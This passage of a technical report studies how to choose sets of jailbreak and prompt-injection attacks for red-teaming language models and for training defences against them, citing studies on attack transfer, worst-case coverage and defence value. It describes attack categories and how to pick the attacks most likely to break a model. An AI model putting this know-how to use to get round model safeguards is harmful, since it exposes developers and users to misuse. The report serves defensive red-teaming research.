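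Checking a union by hand takes less work than checking a whole table. A person needs to confirm only one real success per request, so with 360 requests, most of the checking is done after reading a few hundred responses from the chosen set. If a request's only success turns out to be false, the team can correct that cell and run greedy selection again. The team can also set a stricter rule for each cell, such as requiring two successes from the same attack. Coverage stays submodular under this rule because the table still holds 0s and 1s. Requiring successes from two different attacks would break submodularity, as an earlier section showed.

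### Attacks chosen on other models

A new target adds an error that more requests to the old target won't reduce. If every set's coverage differs by at most δ between the two targets, the earlier derivation still works with ε + δ in place of ε. But the team can't find δ from tests on the old target alone.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, tested how well prompts chosen on some models work on others. They ran existing attack methods for 200 HarmBench requests on four small "development" models to produce a large pool of prompts. They then selected 500 prompts, using only the results on the development models, and tried them on ten other models. Each prompt was written for one request, so they chose single cells of a success table instead of whole rows.

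They compared four selection rules:

- random choice
- rank by success, which takes the prompts that broke the most development models
- best per request, which goes round the requests in turn and takes the prompt that broke the most development models for each
- a combination, which takes the best prompt for each request and fills the remaining places by rank

They reported the average success rate of the prompts and a figure they call versatility, which is union coverage averaged over the ten held-out models. These are the results for single-message attacks:

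| Rule | Average success | Union coverage | Requests with any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Rank by success | 81.8% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best per request | 73.3% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Combination | 80.3% | 81.0% | 100% |

Ranking by success raised the average success rate by nearly 29 points over random choice, so the prompts that worked on the development models usually worked elsewhere. But it raised union coverage by only 0.2 points, because the top prompts were concentrated on the easier requests and 22.5% of requests had no prompt. Choosing the best prompt for each request gave a somewhat lower average success rate than ranking by success but raised coverage by almost 19 points. In a second experiment, with attacks that take several messages, ranking by success left out fewer requests. Coverage was 59.5% with random choice, 76.1% with ranking by success, and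 85.5% with the best attack for each request.

Zhang and colleagues call their rules greedy, but none of the rules appears to use marginal gains. Suppose the first prompt for a request breaks three of the four development models. A second prompt that breaks the same three would rank above one that breaks only the fourth, even though repeating the same three adds no coverage on those models. Greedy selection in this report's sense might therefore have done better still, but they didn't test it.

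The chosen attacks worked well on most new models. Those chosen with rank by success had a higher ASR on ten of 13 held-out models than on the average development model. This didn't depend much on the held-out models being related to the development models. When the researchers removed the Llama models from development and selected again, the ASR on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B went from 93.8% to 93.6%. Defences made a bigger difference. The ASR was only 7.0% on a version of Llama 3 with an added defence against jailbreaks, so a set's success on weakly defended models may be a poor predictor of its success on a well-defended one.

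The study held out models but not requests, so its results don't show how well the method would work on new requests. That is acceptable for a benchmark, which reuses the same prompts, but a red team would need to hold out both models and requests.

Attacks chosen by testing one version of a model can also fail on a newer version. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-guided attacks that were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, although the newer version was at least as vulnerable in the other four areas.

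### The worst of several targets

A team that doesn't know which target it will face can maximise average coverage over the candidate targets, and this average is submodular. But the set with the best average may never break one of the targets. Suppose two attacks each break a different half of the requests on target 1 and nothing on target 2, while a third breaks 40% on target 2 only. With k = 2, the first two attacks have the best average, but they cover all of target 1 and none of target 2. Replacing one of them with the third would cover 50% of target 1 and 40% of target 2.

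The obvious alternative is to maximise coverage on whichever target the set does worst against. This isn't submodular, and greedy selection can fail badly, as an example adapted from Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, shows:

| Attack | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0% |
| Y | 0% | 100% |
| V | 1% | 1% |
| W | a different 1% | a different 1% |

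Y alone adds nothing to the worst case, because target 1 stays at zero, but it adds 100 points after X. Its gain grows as the set grows, so the worst case is not submodular. With k = 2, greedy selection takes V first, since X and Y each gain nothing at that point, and then W. This gives a worst case of 2%, whereas X and Y together would have reached 100%.

Krause and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm limited to k items can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible worst-case result, or even a fraction that shrinks exponentially as the problem grows.

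Their solution is to allow more than k items. The full account, Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, calls the method the Submodular Saturation algorithm. For a red team it would work like this:

1. Pick a coverage level c that every target should reach.
2. Cap the coverage on each target at c, so that going above c earns nothing, and average the capped figures. This average is monotone and submodular, and it equals c only when every target has reached c.
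3. Add attacks greedily until the average equals c.
4. If that took too many attacks, try a lower c. Otherwise try a higher one, halving the range each time.

In the example with X and Y, a level of 100% works immediately. X raises the capped average by 50 points, while V and W each raise it by one point, so the method picks X and then Y.

The resulting set is at least as good in the worst case as the best set of k attacks, but it may need up to 1 + ln(M) times as many attacks, where M is the largest number of successes any one attack has across all targets. With four targets and 360 requests, if the most successful attack works on half of all target-request pairs, M is 720 and the factor is 7.6, so matching the best ten attacks could take as many as 75. Krause and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can guarantee a much smaller factor.

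In practice the method may need no extra attacks. In a test on placing rainfall sensors, it was limited to k sensors and still did far better than greedy selection on the worst-covered location. It came close to a carefully tuned search method and beat it with 30 or more sensors. Its average over all locations was about as good as that from optimising the average directly.

A red team usually has only a few targets, which makes its problem easier than the general one. *Multi-objective Maximization of Monotone Submodular Functions with Cardinality Constraint* (Udwani, 2017) notes that the impossibility result holds only when the number of objectives grows with k. When k is very large compared with the number of targets, an efficient method can get close to 1 − 1/e without extra attacks. This is little use for small sets, because with four targets and ten attacks the guarantee in Udwani's formula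 is zero.

A cruder method does have a guarantee for small sets. The team divides its k places equally among the m targets and fills each share greedily for a different target. The result for each target is then at least 1 − e^(−1/m) of the best possible worst-case result, which is 39% for two targets and 22% for four.

Protecting against several targets also takes more testing. For 50 attacks and k = 5, estimating every set's coverage within 0.05 takes about 3,650 requests for one target and only about 3,930 for four. But the team has to run every attack on every request against all four targets, so the number of tests rises from about 183,000 to 786,000.

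## Is the set most likely to break a model also the best one for improving it?

The set most likely to break a model is not necessarily the best one for improving it, because union coverage counts only the first success on each request. That suits a benchmark like the one Zhang and colleagues built, which only has to measure how easily a model breaks, but a developer who wants to repair the model has to block every way of breaking it.

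In the 12-request table, C and D together break every request, so adding A does not increase F. But if the developer blocked C and D and changed nothing else, A would still break 8 requests.

The score can give credit for a second route by counting weaknesses as well as requests. Suppose A and B exploit the same weakness, while C and D each exploit a different one. If each combination of request and weakness counts separately, the developer has 20 things to fix: 8 from A (which include all 7 of B's), 6 from C and 6 from D. C and D reveal 12 of the 20, while A with either C or D reveals 14, so the best pair has changed. The new score is still a form of coverage, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee. Deciding which attacks exploit the same weakness is the hard part.

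*AutoPI* compared two ways of searching for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads. Each made up to 529 attempts per scenario against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Reworking one strong starting attack broke 67.0% of scenarios but used only 20 of the 34 techniques in the paper's taxonomy. Trying every technique in turn broke 42.9% but found 31 that worked, which gives the model's developer a fuller list of weaknesses.

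A search that is free to use any technique can also miss a weakness. *AutoPI* cites Google DeepMind tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

### Measuring attacks by the defence they produce

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, directly measure how useful a set of attacks S is to a defender. They defend a model using the attacks in S, test it on held-out attacks, and call the resulting safety score v(S), the value of S. The score runs from 0 to 1 and can include a penalty for refusing harmless requests.

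The experiments used two kinds of defence. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on safety data made from the attacks. In-context defence leaves the model unchanged and puts examples of the attacks, with suitable responses, into its prompt. With either defence, finding v(S) for a new set requires building and testing another defended system, whereas a team can calculate F for any set from its existing success table.

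In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B was defended with one attack category at a time, from a pool of ten. The categories' ranking by attack success rate (ASR) on the undefended model had a Spearman correlation of only 0.215 with their ranking by value for defense.

| Attack category | ASR | ASR rank | Value | Value rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
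| Roleplay | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Roleplay attacks never broke the undefended model, so they would add nothing to the coverage of any set, yet they produced the second-best defence. The roleplay examples may have shown the model how to refuse a disguised request, which may have helped against other disguises too.

With only ten categories, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.75. Only 0.058 separates first place from seventh, so small measurement errors could also reorder the values. The roleplay result still shows that an attack with zero ASR can be useful for defence.

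### Choosing a set by its value

Zhou and colleagues rank attacks by how much they contribute to the defence, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. An attack's Shapley value is its marginal gain averaged over every order in which the attacks could join the set.

For union coverage, this amounts to splitting the credit for each request equally among the attacks that break it. In the 12-request table, D gets credit for 3.5 requests, C for 3.3, A for 2.8 and B for 2.3, and the top two, D and C, are also the best pair. The method can fail when the pool contains copies. Suppose two identical attacks break the same 8 requests, and a third attack is the only one that breaks 3 other requests. Each copy gets credit for 4 requests and the third attack for 3, so the two copies rank highest. Together they break only 8 requests, while one copy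 plus the third attack would break 11.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also choose whole sets, using a framework called A-MESS (Minimal Effective Attack-Subset Selection). The first of its two versions is greedy selection with v in place of F. For ten attacks and k = 4, it needs 34 evaluations, compared with 210 for trying every set of four.

The second version evaluates a sample of sets, trains a predictor to estimate the value of the rest, and picks the set with the highest predicted value. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B with adversarial training, a predictor trained on 150 sets explained 83% of the variation in value among 150 others. Its average error was 0.066, so it can separate good sets from bad ones but could easily rank two good ones in the wrong order.

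The comparison of the methods with the true optimum involved 90 synthetic problems with 20 attacks each, and calculating the value of all 1,048,576 possible sets in each problem. The problems involved no real attacks or models. Their formulas included diminishing gains, a small bonus for variety, and pairs of attacks that were either redundant or complementary.

The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, where 0% is the average random set and 100% is the best set of that size.

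| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value alone | 100% | 53% | 47% | 38% | 32% |
| Highest Shapley value | 65% | 61% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| A-MESS, greedy | 100% | 85% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| A-MESS, predictor | 60% | 73% | 74% | 80% | 85% |

Choosing the attacks that are best individually works less well as k grows, because it ignores how the attacks interact. Greedy selection does much better, and the predictor narrowly overtakes it at k = 9. The greedy sets averaged about 96% of the optimal value for k = 3 and above, which is less impressive given that random sets of nine already averaged 75%. The results also depend on how well the formulas imitate real defences, which nobody has checked in detail.

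### Two attacks and four attacks on Ministral-3-8B

The most realistic selection test used in-context defence on Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral. The score was weighted 80% on resistance to held-out attacks and 20% on willingness to answer harmless requests. The pool again had ten categories, which Zhou and colleagues identify by number in the results.

| Method | Pair | Value | Set of four | Value |
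|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 0.196 | none | 0.196 |
| Random (average of five sets) | various | 0.618 | various | 0.534 |
| Highest ASR | 1, 8 | 0.572 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 0.861 |
| Highest value alone | 2, 4 | 0.538 | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 0.545 |
| Largest loss if removed from the full pool | 2, 8 | 0.645 | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 0.562 |
| A-MESS, both versions | 1, 2 | 0.854 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.940 |

For pairs, choosing the attacks with the highest ASRs did slightly worse than choosing at random and far worse than A-MESS. For sets of four, it did much better than random and came within 0.08 of A-MESS, and the two methods chose three of the same attacks. ASR was therefore of some use on this model, but unreliable. The A-MESS pair did almost as well as the four attacks with the highest ASRs.

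The pool contains only ten attack types, which are broad categories rather than individual attacks. They form just 45 pairs, so a team could test every pair and find the best one for certain. A-MESS found the best of the sets compared, which may not be the best possible. Choosing from hundreds of attacks would be much harder, and these results give little evidence of how well either version would work at that scale.

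The experiment also leaves the question in this section's heading partly open. Zhou and colleagues compared A-MESS with the attacks that have the highest individual ASRs, which can have poor union coverage, as earlier sections showed. They didn't test the set with the highest F, so we don't know whether it would have produced a better or worse defence than the attacks with the highest ASRs.

### Why the 63% guarantee need not apply

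The 1 − 1/e guarantee for greedy selection requires that adding an attack never lowers the score and that an attack's gain never grows as the set grows. Union coverage meets both conditions, but the value of a defence can break either one.

The Ministral results violate the first condition. Attacks 2 and 8 scored 0.645, but adding attacks 7 and 9 lowered the score to 0.562. Random sets of four also scored lower on average than random pairs. Extra examples might confuse a model or make it refuse more harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues don't separate these effects. They also don't give margins of error, so some of the drop may be noise.

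The second condition fails when attacks complement each other. Suppose the test attacks all combine role-play with translation, and a model resists them only after training on both. Adding role-play to the training set then helps a lot, but only if translation is already there. Greedy selection can therefore miss the pair, as it could when a request counted only after two successes.

The Ministral results may include a real case. Attack 1 wasn't among the four best individual attacks, but it and attack 2 formed the best pair. That alone doesn't prove that the two complement each other, because attack 1 may just have overlapped less with attack 2 than the other attacks did.

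Zhou and colleagues don't claim any guarantee for A-MESS. Its greedy version did well on their synthetic problems, which included complementary pairs, but a developer can't assume it will reach 63% of the best value on a new model.

### Does training on more kinds of attack help?

If measuring the value of many sets is impractical, a developer can simply train on as many kinds of attack as possible. A model trained on only a few patterns may learn to recognise those and little else.

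This matters in practice because automated attackers tend to repeat whatever works. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sorted about 250 prompts from each of two attackers into 35 strategies. One strategy dominated the prompts from the attacker trained against a fixed model, while the attacker trained alongside a defender that kept improving used a balanced mix. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with the model of that name, which OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. Training against a single defender often led to a narrow range of attacks, and using several different defenders helped.

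The best-known evidence that narrow attacks make poor training data comes from He, Wang and colleagues' *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful prompt injections that clustered around two templates. Attacks from one unseen family then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7% before the training.

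The other results are more favourable to narrow training. The average ASR across all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the ASR for an attack that adapts to the model fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The fixed-attack tests used 420 cases, so a rise of five points in one family could be partly chance. Ordinary usefulness declined more clearly, as the share of tasks the model completed without any attack fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

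He et al. also compared an attacker rewarded only for success with one also rewarded for new strategies. For each of five successive phases, they trained a fresh defender on that phase's attacks and tested it on an unseen attack. The attack success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last with the success-only attacker, and fell from 50% to 20% with the diversity reward. The trend favours diversity, but the final difference is only five percentage points.

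Changing what the model learned to do had a larger effect. Training it to check that each action followed from the user's task reduced the average attack success rate of the unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%.

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to resist jailbreaks by drafting a summary of their answer and checking its safety before replying. Adding prompts from three more attack methods to the training data improved resistance to two methods that weren't in it. The addition also enlarged the dataset from 63,000 examples to about 80,000, so variety wasn't the only difference. Size may not have mattered much, though, because 500 examples drawn at random from the larger set worked nearly as well as all of it. One of the two unseen methods, a tree search, resembles PAIR, which was in the training data.

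Other defences needed little variety in their training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. Trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Training on those requests plus two families of jailbreaks gave 96.6%, and training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.3%. These averages include attacks of the kinds used in training, but they provide no evidence that the broader mixture was better.

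*ARMOR* (2025) removed three jailbreak strategies, about a fifth of its strategy-based examples, from the training data. The model still resisted those strategies better than two competing methods did. Describing the missing strategies to the model during use made it even safer. A developer may therefore be able to cover some gaps without retraining.

Evidence from image recognition is also mixed. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that training detectors on more varied attacks helped them resist unseen ones, but the benefit depended heavily on how closely the training data matched the test data.

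A gap in the training data can make a model worse. *AutoPI* cites an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 5.5, which found that training early versions to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user had pasted.

The largest example of broad training is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues sorted some of those attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding, where the model works on software with tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests. Training on weaker attacks can therefore give a model some resistance to stronger ones, but OpenAI didn't report how training on the stronger half would compare.

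None of these studies trained a model on a set of attacks chosen for its union coverage. *AutoPI* leaves to future work a related test that would train defenders on attacks from different red-teaming methods, with equal training budgets, and compare how well the defenders resist new adaptive attacks.
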